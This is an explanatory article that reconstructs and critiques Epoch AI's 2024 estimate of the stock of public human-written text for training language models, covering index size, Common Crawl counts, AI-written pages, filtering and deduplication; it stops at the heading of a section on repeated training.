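# Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the stock of public human-written text

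## What the estimate says and how it is calculated

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting each next piece of text from the pieces before it. Developers train them on trillions of words, mostly from the web. The supply of human-written text is finite, and in June 2024 the nonprofit research group Epoch AI estimated that the public stock was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and averages about 0.8 of an English word, or 4 bytes of plain text, so the central estimate is about 240 trillion words.

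Pablo Villalobos, Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Marius Hobbhahn made the estimate. *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out the full argument. The headline figure of 300 trillion tokens comes from a shorter summary on Epoch's website, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). An earlier paper by the same six, also called *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), gave a far smaller number for high-quality text.

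The estimate matters to developers because larger models need more training text. A model's size is measured in parameters, the values adjusted during training. For a fixed amount of computing, the best results come from about 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule that Villalobos and colleagues take from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). Under this rule, a model ten times larger needs ten times the text. The largest known training sets of mid-2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, and such sets have grown 2.7-fold a year, according to its *AI in 2030*. When the text runs short, "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore," says Besiroglu, quoted in O'Brien's *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’* (2024).

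### What "public" and "human-generated" cover

Epoch defines public text as text on the indexed web, which consists of the pages in search engines' indexes. It uses Google's index as a proxy for the whole indexed web. The indexed web includes news sites, blogs, reference works and open forums such as Reddit. It excludes private messages, email and the deep web, which search engines cannot reach and which contains most posts on closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

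The estimate leaves out a lot of text. For the deep web, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the tokens on each of four platforms, divided each figure by that platform's share of web traffic, and averaged the results to get about 760 trillion, which they trust only to within a factor of ten. They put instant messages at more than 1,000 trillion tokens and email at roughly 625 trillion. The figure for messages is too low because they converted an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, multiplying by 0.8 when they should have divided. The correct average is about 7 tokens, which raises the total for messages by more than half. This doesn't change the headline estimate, which excludes messages, but it means that "public" excludes more text than it includes.

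Epoch limited its estimate to public text for practical reasons. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Non-public text is also split among rival companies, so no single developer is likely to train on all of it. Epoch also suspects that social media posts make poorer training material than ordinary web pages.

The term "human-generated" excludes text written by AI models. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues judged that such synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. By September 2025, however, Epoch AI listed synthetic data, along with images, video and audio, as a reason why developers would probably not run out of data even if they exhausted public human text. Epoch meant to count only human-generated text, but its calculation starts from a count of web pages and does not subtract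 those written by machines.

### The estimate of 2022 and why it changed

In the earlier paper, Villalobos and colleagues made two estimates. For text of any quality, they combined five models into a range of about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. To help readers interpret such a wide range, they wrote that 100 trillion words might be within reach of one rich company, while 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record phone calls and text messages.

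Epoch defined high-quality text as text that had passed a human filter, such as an editor, a peer reviewer or the votes of forum users. It estimated the number of words in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code, assumed that these three sources make up 30% to 50% of a good training set, and scaled up the total to 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Epoch's later summary rounds this to 10 trillion tokens.

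On that basis, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would run out of high-quality text at a median date of mid-2024 if training sets kept growing at their historical rate, or early 2024 if they grew in step with computing power. The warning on the same page that high-quality text would be gone "before 2026" refers to the late end of the 90% ranges.

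Two findings from 2023 overturned this. Penedo and colleagues found that carefully filtered web text can produce better models than curated collections of books and papers. Because the web is much larger than any library, far more text now counted as good enough for training. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text several times works nearly as well as training on new text, so a given stock can support more training. Each full pass through the training data is called an epoch (no relation to the organisation).

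In the web summary, Villalobos and colleagues say the first finding raised the estimate fivefold and the second raised it by a factor of 2 to 5. Multiplying the 2022 figure of 10 trillion by both factors gives 100 to 250 trillion, which is still below the 2024 estimate of 300 trillion. The factors are rounded explanations of why the estimate rose, and the 2024 calculation does not start from the 2022 figure.

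### The calculation

It starts from the web. Epoch first estimates the raw stock, meaning all the text on the indexed web in tokens, before any adjustment for quality or repetition:

raw stock = web pages × bytes of plain text per page × tokens per byte × growth

The growth term carries the count forward to later years, and the example below sets it to one. Two adjustments then turn the raw stock into the effective stock, which is what the 300 trillion refers to:

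effective stock = raw stock × usable share × repetition multiplier

The usable share is the fraction of web text that a developer can train on without markedly reducing the model's performance. Epoch puts it at 10% to 40%, based on filtering experiments. The repetition multiplier is the amount of fresh text that would give the same result as repeated passes through the available text, divided by the amount of available text. If four passes through 1 trillion tokens improve a model as much as 3.5 trillion fresh tokens would, the multiplier is 3.5.

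The published inputs are 250 billion pages, a figure inferred from the number of results Google reports for common and rare words, and 7,000 bytes of text per page. At 4 bytes per token:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 437 trillion tokens

The conversion from bytes to tokens is the least uncertain part of the estimate. Villalobos and colleagues tested three tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, on 1,000 web pages and found that each gave 4.2 to 4.4 characters per token. Dividing the number of bytes by 4 therefore overstates the token count by 5% to 10%, which hardly matters here. The ratio differs for some material that most web pages don't consist of, such as mathematics problems, which had 2.2 characters per token.

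Epoch's published median for the raw stock is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The median differs from the 437 trillion that comes from multiplying single numbers because Epoch gives each input a range. It treats most of these ranges as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Errors are then proportional, so the true value is as likely to be more than double the middle estimate as less than half of it. This suits a quantity like the number of web pages, which could easily be several times higher or lower than estimated but can never fall below zero.

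A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the ranges. A computer draws a random value for each input, favouring likelier values, multiplies the values together and records the product. It repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the value that half of the products fall below. For the page count, the median is 250 billion and the 95% range runs from 100 billion to 1,200 billion, so the top is nearly five times the median, while the median is only two and a half times the bottom. This upward skew pulls the simulated median above the simple product.

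The rest of the arithmetic is a reconstruction from the published ranges. The geometric midpoint of 10% to 40% is 20%, which is twice the low end and half the high end. A fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion tokens of usable text. This is ten times the 2022 figure, though the web summary gives the increase as five times. The last factor is the repetition multiplier, for which Epoch's two texts use different ranges.

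| Source of the multiplier | Range | Middle | Effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web summary | 2 to 5 | 3.2 | about 320 trillion |
| Full paper | 3 to 5 | 3.9 | about 400 trillion |

This would explain why the summary gives 300 trillion tokens while the paper's chart of the stock shows 400 trillion.

The reconstruction can be checked against a follow-up from August 2024, in which Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens. Epoch AI explained in a footnote that it had applied a fivefold penalty for quality and a fivefold gain for repeated epochs, which cancel in the median. The quality penalty is the same 20% as before, but the gain is higher than the middle of either range in the table and raises the effective stock to 500 trillion. The same calculation has therefore given 300, 400 and 500 trillion within a few months, depending on the gain assumed from repetition.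 Epoch AI describes the 500 trillion as the amount left after deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies, but none of the four terms in the raw-stock formula removes copies.

### Where the width of the range comes from

With the summary's multiplier of 2 to 5, the low ends of all the inputs multiply to 26 trillion tokens and the high ends to 4,200 trillion. The published range of 100 to 1,000 trillion is much narrower because a simulation rarely draws every input from the same end of its range.

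The inputs contribute unequally to the remaining uncertainty. Multiplication becomes addition on a log scale, so if the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms (a standard measure of spread) add up. Each input's share can then be calculated from the published ranges. The table uses the paper's multiplier.

| Input | 95% range | High end ÷ low end | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
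| Number of pages | 100 to 1,200 billion | 12 | 62% |
| Other terms of the raw stock, taken together | inferred from the raw stock's range | 3.5 | 16% |
| Usable share | 10% to 40% | 4 | 19% |
| Repetition multiplier | 3 to 5 | 1.7 | 3% |

Roughly three fifths of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages on the indexed web. If that number were known exactly, the reconstructed 90% range around 320 trillion tokens would narrow from about 80–1,250 trillion to about 135–770 trillion. Knowing the usable share exactly instead would narrow it only slightly, to 95–1,100 trillion.

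The multiplier's tiny contribution to the variance may be misleading, because Villalobos and colleagues began with a range of 3 to 15 and capped it at 5. With the wider range, repetition would have accounted for about a fifth of the variance, as much as the usable share does. The assumption of independence may also be wrong. A larger index probably holds a larger proportion of junk, so a high page count would tend to go with a low usable share. The two errors would then partly offset each other, making the true range somewhat narrower than the reconstructed one.

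The headline estimate of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens is a 90% range, while its inputs are given as 95% ranges, which makes the estimate look a little more certain than its inputs. At 95%, the range would be roughly 80 to 1,250 trillion. This difference is small compared with the rounding, since both ends of the published range are exact powers of ten.

Epoch estimated the stock to forecast when models would use all of it. Villalobos and colleagues compared the stock with the growth of training sets and gave a median date of 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. The date would be earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text. If training sets grow 2.7-fold a year, a tenfold difference in the stock moves the date by little more than two years, so a rough estimate could be enough for this forecast.

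## How much text the web holds: counts and samples

Google doesn't publish the size of its index, the most uncertain input to Epoch's estimate. Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from search results using a method from *Estimating search engine index size variability* (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016), which tracked the sizes of Google's and Bing's indexes for almost nine years.

### Estimating Google's index from word counts

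The method starts from a reference collection of web pages that researchers can count in full. If a word occurs on half of the pages in the collection and Google reports 1 billion results for it, Google's index should hold about 2 billion pages. In general:

index size = Google's result count for a word ÷ share of reference pages containing the word

An estimate based on a single word is unreliable, because the word may be more common in the collection than on the web at large. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation with many "pivot words", spaced evenly by the logarithm of their frequency, from words on most pages down to words on one page in several thousand. A random selection would consist almost entirely of rare words, whose frequencies differ most from one collection to another. Researchers then pool the estimates.

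An invented example shows the arithmetic for a reference collection of 1 million pages:

| Pivot word | Reference pages with the word | Results reported by Google | Implied size of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 600,000 | 150 billion | 250 billion |
| basketball | 10,000 | 2 billion | 200 billion |
| reticular | 100 | 60 million | 600 billion |

The median of the three answers is 250 billion pages. The mean is 350 billion, because one high value pulls it up.

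Epoch's real results are lopsided in the same way. Villalobos and his co-authors used 100 pivot words and took their frequencies from RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of pages from Common Crawl, the free public archive behind most open training sets. The mean of their estimates was 330 billion pages, well above the median of 250 billion.

Epoch's 95% range for the size of the index, 100 to 1,200 billion pages, is the spread of 100 estimates, each based on a single word. If the errors in these estimates were independent, pooling them would give the size to within about 15%. Epoch was sensible to keep the full range, because the most serious errors affect every word and pooling can't remove them. But the spread doesn't measure those shared errors, so the range could be too wide or too narrow.

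The result counts are one source of shared error. For each word, a search engine stores a list of the pages that contain it. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president of search, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google in October 2023 that Google puts the likely good pages at the front of each list and doesn't read to the end because that would take too long (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). A search engine that stops partway has no exact total, and van den Bosch and colleagues note that modern engines typically extrapolate one from the part they have read.

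The count also depends on how Google is queried. Epoch used Google's programming interface, which returned about twice as many results as the ordinary search page used in the older study. Villalobos and colleagues give this as the main reason their figure is so much higher than the earlier ones. But the older series peaked at 49 billion pages in December 2011, and doubling that gives only about 100 billion. Epoch's figure is still 2.5 times higher, a larger gap than the doubling explains.

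The date of measurement matters even more. In the older series, Google's index apparently grew from 2 billion pages in late November 2014 to 46 billion six weeks later. The estimates based on different words rose and fell together, and 20 of the 24 changes Google announced to its systems coincided with a jump or a step. A single measurement may therefore be unrepresentative. Repeating the measurement has also become harder. The daily series continued on a website until 15 January 2025, when Google's counts could no longer be retrieved automatically, according to de Kunder's *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* (2025). The site's last figure, 3.98 billion pages, dates from the day the data failed and is best ignored.

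The reference collection can also introduce error. When van den Bosch and colleagues tested the method on collections of known size, its estimates were within 4% for Wikipedia and 7% for Reuters news stories but 126% too high for the *New York Times*. One likely reason is that the newspaper's articles were longer, averaging 837 words against 478 for the reference pages, so any given word was more likely to appear in them. Epoch's estimate may have the same problem. The RefinedWeb pages in its tokenizer test averaged about 2,700 characters, while an ordinary page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of text. If Google also counts words in the menus and footers that RefinedWeb leaves out, the method will overestimate the size of the index, which could explain part of the missing factor of 2.5.

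The share of web text that is in English could raise the estimate. About 45% of Common Crawl's pages are in English, but English makes up only 20% of web content according to one survey that Epoch cites. If the lower figure is right, English pivot words are rarer on the web than Epoch assumed, and the index is 2.25 times as large as Epoch estimated.

The trial produced a figure that doesn't depend on result counts. A government lawyer suggested to Nayak that Google's index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. "I don't know the specific number, but maybe," he answered, and he agreed that the number had come down for a time. With Epoch's other inputs, 400 billion pages would hold 700 trillion tokens, compared with 437 trillion for 250 billion pages. But not all of Google's documents are web pages. Zyppy's *How Many Pages Is Google’s Search Index Size?*, an article on a search-marketing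 site, points out that they include books, patents and scientific papers. Nayak's answer doesn't settle the exact size, but it makes an index of hundreds of billions of pages more believable than the tens of billions in the older series.

### What Common Crawl adds

Common Crawl provides a firmer number because its crawler has downloaded the pages. The number is easy to misread because a capture is one download of one page, and the crawler returns to many pages repeatedly. Common Crawl therefore separates new addresses from revisits and from duplicates within the same monthly crawl.

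Villalobos and colleagues describe the archive as "over 250 billion web pages", and Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) puts it at over 300 billion. Both figures are for captures. The number of unique addresses, which Epoch gives in an appendix, was only 75 billion in 2024. It is pure coincidence that the number of captures matches Epoch's median for Google's index. The unique addresses give the amount of text:

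75 billion × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 130 trillion tokens

The amount of text in the archived pages is a rough lower bound on the raw stock, and it equals the low end of Epoch's 95% range for the indexed web. The bound is only rough because some of those pages have since disappeared and others were never in Google's index.

In *CC as % of the web?*, a discussion started by Allison (2025), someone asked Common Crawl's users what share of the open web the archive covers. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied that the open web has no fixed size, because servers generate most pages on request, according to the visitor's country, cookies and other details. Rich Skrenta of Common Crawl called the web "fractally infinite" and warned that aggressive crawling soon leads to endless unhelpful content. The number of pages on the web is therefore undefined until someone decides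 which pages are worth keeping, a decision Epoch left to Google by using Google's index.

Epoch also took the average amount of text per page from Common Crawl, assuming that the pages there resemble those in Google's index. The average rose from 6,100 bytes in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021. Epoch used these values as the ends of its range and 7,000 as the middle. The middle value suits an archive built up over many years but is probably too low for the web of 2024. At the reported growth of 2% to 4% a year, the average page would have reached about 9,000 bytes by then, which would raise the raw stock by more than a quarter.

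Recent data support a figure of this size. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawl of 2.14 billion pages. Its text files take up 5.84 tebibytes compressed, or about 3,000 bytes a page. Compression typically shrinks text to between a third and a half of its original size, so the average page has roughly 6,000 to 9,000 bytes of text. Much of this is menus, notices and other repeated material, which the quality adjustment has to remove.

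Epoch used a figure of 4 bytes per token, with a range of 2 to 5. The low end allows for material such as modern Chinese poetry, where GPT-4's tokenizer averaged 2.1 characters per token. The simple calculation gives 437 trillion tokens at 4 bytes per token, 875 trillion at 2 bytes, and 350 trillion at 5 bytes.

### A check from the number of internet users

Villalobos and colleagues also used how much people write to estimate the amount of text on the internet. Using statistics from large platforms, they estimated that people put between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text online in 2024. They assumed that the average user had always written the same amount, scaled this output down for earlier years, when fewer people were online, and added up the years. The total was 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. This equals about ten years of writing at the 2024 rate.

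Epoch treats the total as an upper bound on the indexed web because it includes closed platforms. The bound is loose, at six times the median for the indexed web. The low end of the total, 1,900 trillion tokens, is below the high end for the indexed web, 2,100 trillion. Private messages may account for most of the total. Epoch's appendix gives about 12 trillion tokens a year for Facebook, Instagram and Twitter together and 165 trillion for Meta's messaging apps. These add up to 177 trillion, close to the 180 trillion at the low end of the yearly range. If the 180 trillion comes from these figures, the model has little to do with web pages.

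Correcting Epoch's conversion error for messages would raise their yearly total from 165 to about 260 trillion tokens. A second error concerns Reddit. The appendix gives 60,000 posts a day at 48 tokens each and 500,000 comments at 21 tokens each:

(60,000 × 48 + 500,000 × 21) × 365 ≈ 4.9 billion tokens a year

The stated total for Reddit is 75 billion, about 15 times what the daily counts imply, so either the daily counts or the total must be wrong. If the daily counts are right, Epoch's estimate for the deep web falls from 760 trillion tokens to about 370 trillion, because it relies on an average of four platforms that include Reddit. The headline estimate doesn't change, because it excludes the deep web.

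In May 2024, the blog Educating Silicon published a separate estimate of 60 to 160 trillion tokens for all high-quality web text. This agrees well with Epoch's figures, which imply about 100 trillion tokens of usable text before any repetition. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates start from Common Crawl, and the blog's author guessed how much good text lies outside it, using reasoning the author called "extremely crude".

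### Whether the web is growing

Epoch assumed the text on the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year. The range is wide because the evidence conflicts. The number of internet users was rising by 2% to 4% a year. Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, although most of it comes from people viewing material rather than writing it. But Google's index showed no lasting growth between 2006 and 2015.

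Villalobos and colleagues suggest three explanations for why the web appears not to be growing. Old pages may vanish about as fast as new ones appear, since studies of link rot find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. Google may be holding its index at a fixed size. Or, because most new internet users live outside the West, both Google and Common Crawl may be missing the growth there.

Nayak's testimony is consistent with an index of fixed size. He told the court that Google can improve its index without enlarging it, by removing junk. In other testimony quoted by Zyppy, he said that web documents had become longer and that Google was storing more information about each one, so the same storage held fewer of them. In that case, the size of the index is a poor measure of the web's growth. The text in the index could still be improving, which would raise the usable share without changing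 the page count.

Link rot matters less for training than for search. A page that disappears from the web disappears from Google, but a developer can still train on the copy in Common Crawl.

Common Crawl's archive is growing. The lowest recent monthly figure is 479 million new addresses, in Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), and the highest is about 700 million, which Paris and colleagues reported for August. Adding the figures from Common Crawl's April announcement, *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* and *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* brings the total for the five months to about 3.1 billion. At that pace, the archive gains 7.5 billion addresses a year, or 10% of the 75 billion that Epoch counted in 2024.

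These addresses are new to the crawler, but the pages behind them may be many years old, so this number does not measure how fast the web is growing. It also depends on how much Common Crawl decides to download. According to Common Crawl's announcements, its October crawl shrank by 17%, from 2.61 billion pages in 2025 to 2.16 billion in 2026, which does not mean that the web shrank by that much.

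### Pages written by AI and pages closed to crawlers

Some of the growth isn't human writing. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues examined 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages, collected between 2019 and 2026. They ran the text through programs that detect AI writing and corrected for the programs' mistakes, using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when people wrote almost all web text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

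The reported rates imply that about 8% of web pages contained AI text when Epoch published its estimate in June 2024. Excluding those pages would hardly have changed a figure with a tenfold range, but excluding pages with AI text has a much larger effect on growth. The share of pages without AI text fell from about 84% in August 2025 to 76% in August 2026. Even if the web grew by 10% that year, the top of Epoch's range, the number of such pages stayed roughly flat. If the web didn't grow, their number fell by about a tenth. Some of the lost pages will be human texts that someone has polished with AI, so the loss of human writing is smaller than the loss of untouched pages.

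Other measurements differ widely, mainly because they count different things. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. They used one of the same detectors as Visokay and colleagues, but reported the share of pages it flagged without correcting for AI text it missed. They also ran it on all the text on each page, while Visokay's team extracted the main text first. The gap between 10% and 24% shows how much the higher figure depends on those choices.

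The share is higher among new pages. Of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Bestvater's team flagged 35%. Only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date, however, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that the dated pages aren't a random sample. The marketing firm Graphite looked only at English articles and lists. It found that the share of new ones written mainly by AI has stayed at about half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). If AI writes between a third and a half of new pages, a web that grows by 10% a year gains only 5% to 7% in human-written pages.

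AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimated that it appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Developers who draw on well-linked sites will therefore collect less of it than average.

Epoch's estimate of public text includes some that AI developers have been asked not to collect. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away, and some publishers also send legal demands, which Common Crawl now lists in a public registry. If a site turns away Common Crawl or an AI company's crawler but admits Google's, its text remains in Google's index, so Epoch's method still counts it. Developers who respect these restrictions therefore have less text to use than the public can read. The difference is greatest for new writing, because a block on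 future visits doesn't remove the copies that developers already hold.

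## How much of the text is worth training on: filtering and deduplication experiments

Much web text is spam, clutter or duplicates, which help a model little and sometimes harm it. Epoch's estimate that 10% to 40% of web text is usable rests on experiments in which researchers cleaned web text in different ways, trained models on the results and compared the models.

### How developers clean web text

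Cleaning starts with text extraction, in which a program picks the main text out of a web page's code and leaves out the menus, footers and advertisements. Common Crawl offers ready-made text files, but these keep much of the clutter. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) found that better extraction programs raised models' average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points. Better extraction also leaves less text. Li's team got 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion downloaded pages, or 1,200 tokens a page, whereas Epoch's average of 7,000 bytes a page comes to 1,750 tokens.

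Next, a small program identifies the language of each page, and the makers of an English collection drop pages in other languages. Simple rules then remove pages that are very short, repeat the same lines or are mostly symbols. Other rules delete single lines, such as "sign in" buttons and counts of likes.

Developers then deduplicate the text. To find near-copies, they usually use MinHash, which reduces each page to a short fingerprint based on its word sequences, so a computer can spot similar pages without comparing every pair in full. Other programs look for long passages that match exactly.

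Many developers finish with model-based scoring, in which a small model rates each page and only the best pages are kept. Li and colleagues found this step key to a good training set. Changing only the scoring model moved results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, between 35% and 44%. Pipelines differ in which of these steps they include and in what order. *FLUX* (2026) describes one with 13 stages, which starts with rules about web addresses and ends by cleaning individual lines.

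Villalobos and colleagues consider one dataset higher quality than another of similar size if it produces a better model. They call this definition "fairly vague". It ranks texts but sets no threshold for usable text, so the usable share depends on the threshold someone chooses.

### The two studies behind the range

The first study is *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023), whose success with web text alone led Epoch to raise its 2022 estimate. The researchers processed every Common Crawl release up to early 2023, using rules but no quality-scoring model, and obtained about 5 trillion English tokens. They excluded Wikipedia, Reddit and other well-known sources so that these couldn't explain the results.

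| Stage | Kept from the previous stage | Left of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Address filter, extraction, English only | 48% | 48% |
| Rule-based filters | 49% | 23% |
| Deduplication | 50% | 12% |

The first row is measured in pages and the other two in tokens. The final 12% figure comes from *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), which describes the models trained on this text.

To test whether each stage helped, Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens from each version of the text. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 52.7% with the unfiltered English text to 54.3% after filtering and 56.2% after deduplication, so deduplication helped slightly more than filtering. Models trained on the Pile, a popular curated collection, scored 53.4%.

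In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much more text they could remove from 7.6 billion tokens that had already passed ordinary filters. They scored each passage by its perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. They then trained a new model on each of several selections, made up of the most predictable, the middle or the most surprising 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of passages.

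Training on the middle half worked best. A model with 124 million parameters trained on it had 0.97% lower perplexity on unseen web text than one trained on everything. The middle 30% gave a gain of 0.80%. With 1.5 billion parameters, the best gain was 1.5%. The smaller models all trained for the same number of steps, so runs with less text repeated it more often during training, and their results reflect both pruning and repetition.

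### How Epoch got from these results to 10% to 40%

Villalobos and colleagues cite the two studies but misreport both. They then say they "believe with 95% certainty" that the usable share lies between 10% and 40%. They give no formula, so the range is a judgement.

The RefinedWeb paper reports that its filters removed 50.8% of the text, not the roughly 30% that Epoch AI cites. Marion and colleagues used a 20% random sample to save computing. Epoch AI mistakes this for the share of text left after ordinary filtering, and concludes that pruning half of it left 10% of the original. Marion and colleagues don't report how much of the original crawl their ordinary filters removed, so their study doesn't support a final share of 10%.

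These errors may explain the ends of the range. The supposed 10% matches the bottom. Keeping 70% of the text after filtering and half of that after pruning gives 35%, which is close to the top. With the correct figure for RefinedWeb, the same calculation gives 49% × 50% ≈ 25%, which is near the range's midpoint of 20%, so the errors have little effect on the central estimate.

A bigger difficulty is that Epoch uses two standards. It sets out to measure how much text developers remove to get the best performance, but it defines the usable share more loosely, as the text they can use without significantly harming performance. Training on Marion's unpruned text gave a result only about 1% worse than training on the best half, so nearly all of it would count as usable under the looser standard. The share of extracted English text worth training on would then be about 49% rather than 25%.

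Researchers also disagree about which text is best. Marion and colleagues got their worst results from the most predictable passages, but Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues got better results by keeping only the most predictable quarter of two web collections, as measured by a simple model trained on Wikipedia. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that, with models of 4.2 billion parameters, the average score on 19 language tasks rose from 22.2 to 25.3 for C4, a fairly clean collection, and from 21.4 to 23.3 for the noisier OSCAR. The two teams used different scoring models. They also tested different abilities, with Marion's team measuring how well a model predicts ordinary web text and Muennighoff's team measuring how well it answers questions and performs other tasks. Which text is usable therefore depends partly on the model's purpose.

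### The same text at different addresses

Epoch states its range as a share of deduplicated text but applies it to a raw stock that still contains duplicates. The 510 trillion tokens count each web address once, but many addresses carry the same text, such as mirrored pages, syndicated news, product descriptions and licences.

RefinedWeb's figures give a rough correction. Deduplication halved the filtered text, and halving the raw stock in the same way changes the calculation as follows:

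510 trillion × 50% × 20% ≈ 51 trillion usable tokens

This is half of the roughly 100 trillion tokens that Epoch's figures imply. With the web summary's repetition multiplier, the effective stock falls from about 320 trillion to 160 trillion.

The correction may be slightly too large, because some of RefinedWeb's duplicates were probably repeat downloads of the same address, which Epoch has already excluded. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) is a better guide. It describes a large English collection made from 96 Common Crawl releases. Removing near-copies within each release separately cut the text by 44%, from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. Repeat downloads should be rare within one release, so most of these copies came from different addresses. The same 44% cut would leave an effective stock of about 180 trillion tokens.

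The low end of Epoch's range for the usable share of text, 10%, only partly accounts for the problem. Ten percent of 510 trillion tokens is 51 trillion, the same as the corrected central estimate. Epoch therefore treats as unlikely a low value that is the middle of the corrected range, which runs from 5% to 20%.

Muennighoff and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether developers need to remove duplicates. Deduplication raised the average score of models trained on OSCAR from 21.4 to 22.8, but lowered it for models trained on C4 from 22.2 to 20.5. C4 already had fairly few duplicates. RefinedWeb's strict method removed only 7.6% of it, while Muennighoff's team dropped every document that shared a 100-character passage with another and lost almost 90%. The whole drop on C4 came from three of the 19 tasks, a set of yes/no questions and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another,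 where scores fell almost to zero. The average for the other 16 tasks barely changed.

FineWeb provides stronger evidence for the objection. Its makers first removed duplicates across all 96 releases, which left only 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of this text was hardly better than one trained on text with all its duplicates. To find out why, they examined a release from 2013 that had lost 90% of its text because the same text appeared in later releases. A model trained on the removed text was better than one trained on the remaining text, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many releases, so keeping only one copy of each page gives junk a larger share of the total.

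This is a good reason to leave some copies in a training set, but it doesn't make them new text. Training on a second copy has much the same effect as training on the first copy again. Epoch's repetition multiplier already accounts for repeated training on the same text, so including copies in the stock as well counts the same benefit twice.

### What later collections kept

FineWeb provides a direct measure of the usable share. Common Crawl's 250 billion captures held about 437 trillion tokens, assuming Epoch's average page length. If 45% of those tokens were English, the same share as for pages, FineWeb was selected from about 197 trillion tokens. Collections without repeat downloads should instead be compared with the 130 trillion tokens at distinct addresses, of which about 58 trillion were English.

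| Collection and stage | English tokens kept | English tokens available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb after basic filters | 36 trillion | 197 trillion | 18% |
| FineWeb after deduplication within each release | 20 trillion | 197 trillion | 10% |
| FineWeb as published | 15 trillion | 197 trillion | 8% |
| FineWeb after deduplication across all releases | 4 trillion | 58 trillion | 7% |
| RefinedWeb | 5 trillion | 58 trillion | 9% |

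The shares are approximate because the collections end at different dates, but they suggest that Epoch's midpoint of 20% is about right for filtering alone. After deduplication as well, the share is 7% to 10%. Applying that share to Epoch's raw stock gives about 35 to 50 trillion tokens of usable text. With the summary's multiplier, the effective stock is roughly 110 to 160 trillion tokens, near the bottom of Epoch's published range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

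The true share could be higher for the indexed web than for Common Crawl, because Google removes junk from its index and an average page there may hold more useful text. The result also depends on the cleaning rules. *SWEb* (2024) ran its own pipeline and FineWeb's on the same Scandinavian pages, and its own kept 60% more tokens. Even a single rule can have a large effect. In FineWeb's tests of C4's rules, dropping every line without closing punctuation removed about 30% of the tokens, while the other rules together removed only about 7% and gave a better model.

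Developers who filter text with model-based scoring keep far less of it. Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion of their 240 trillion tokens, or 1.6%, although that pool included other languages and repeat downloads. FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, has 1.3 trillion tokens, or 9% of the published collection. Models trained on it do much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on all of FineWeb. Developers can be this selective while text is plentiful, but the rejected pages may still be useful, since models trained on all of FineWeb also perform well.

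Developers seldom disclose their training sets, even when they release the model, so open datasets are the best available guide to how much of the stock is already in use. FineWeb has grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the 100 trillion usable tokens that Epoch's figures imply, but about two fifths of the 35 to 50 trillion that remain after deduplication.

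Both fractions overstate how much distinct text FineWeb contains, because it includes many pages several times. The 4 trillion tokens left after deduplication across all releases are about a tenth of the lower estimate. FineWeb is also limited to English pages from Common Crawl, so a company that runs its own crawler and trains on many languages can collect considerably more.

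## How much repeated training adds: experiments with several epochs

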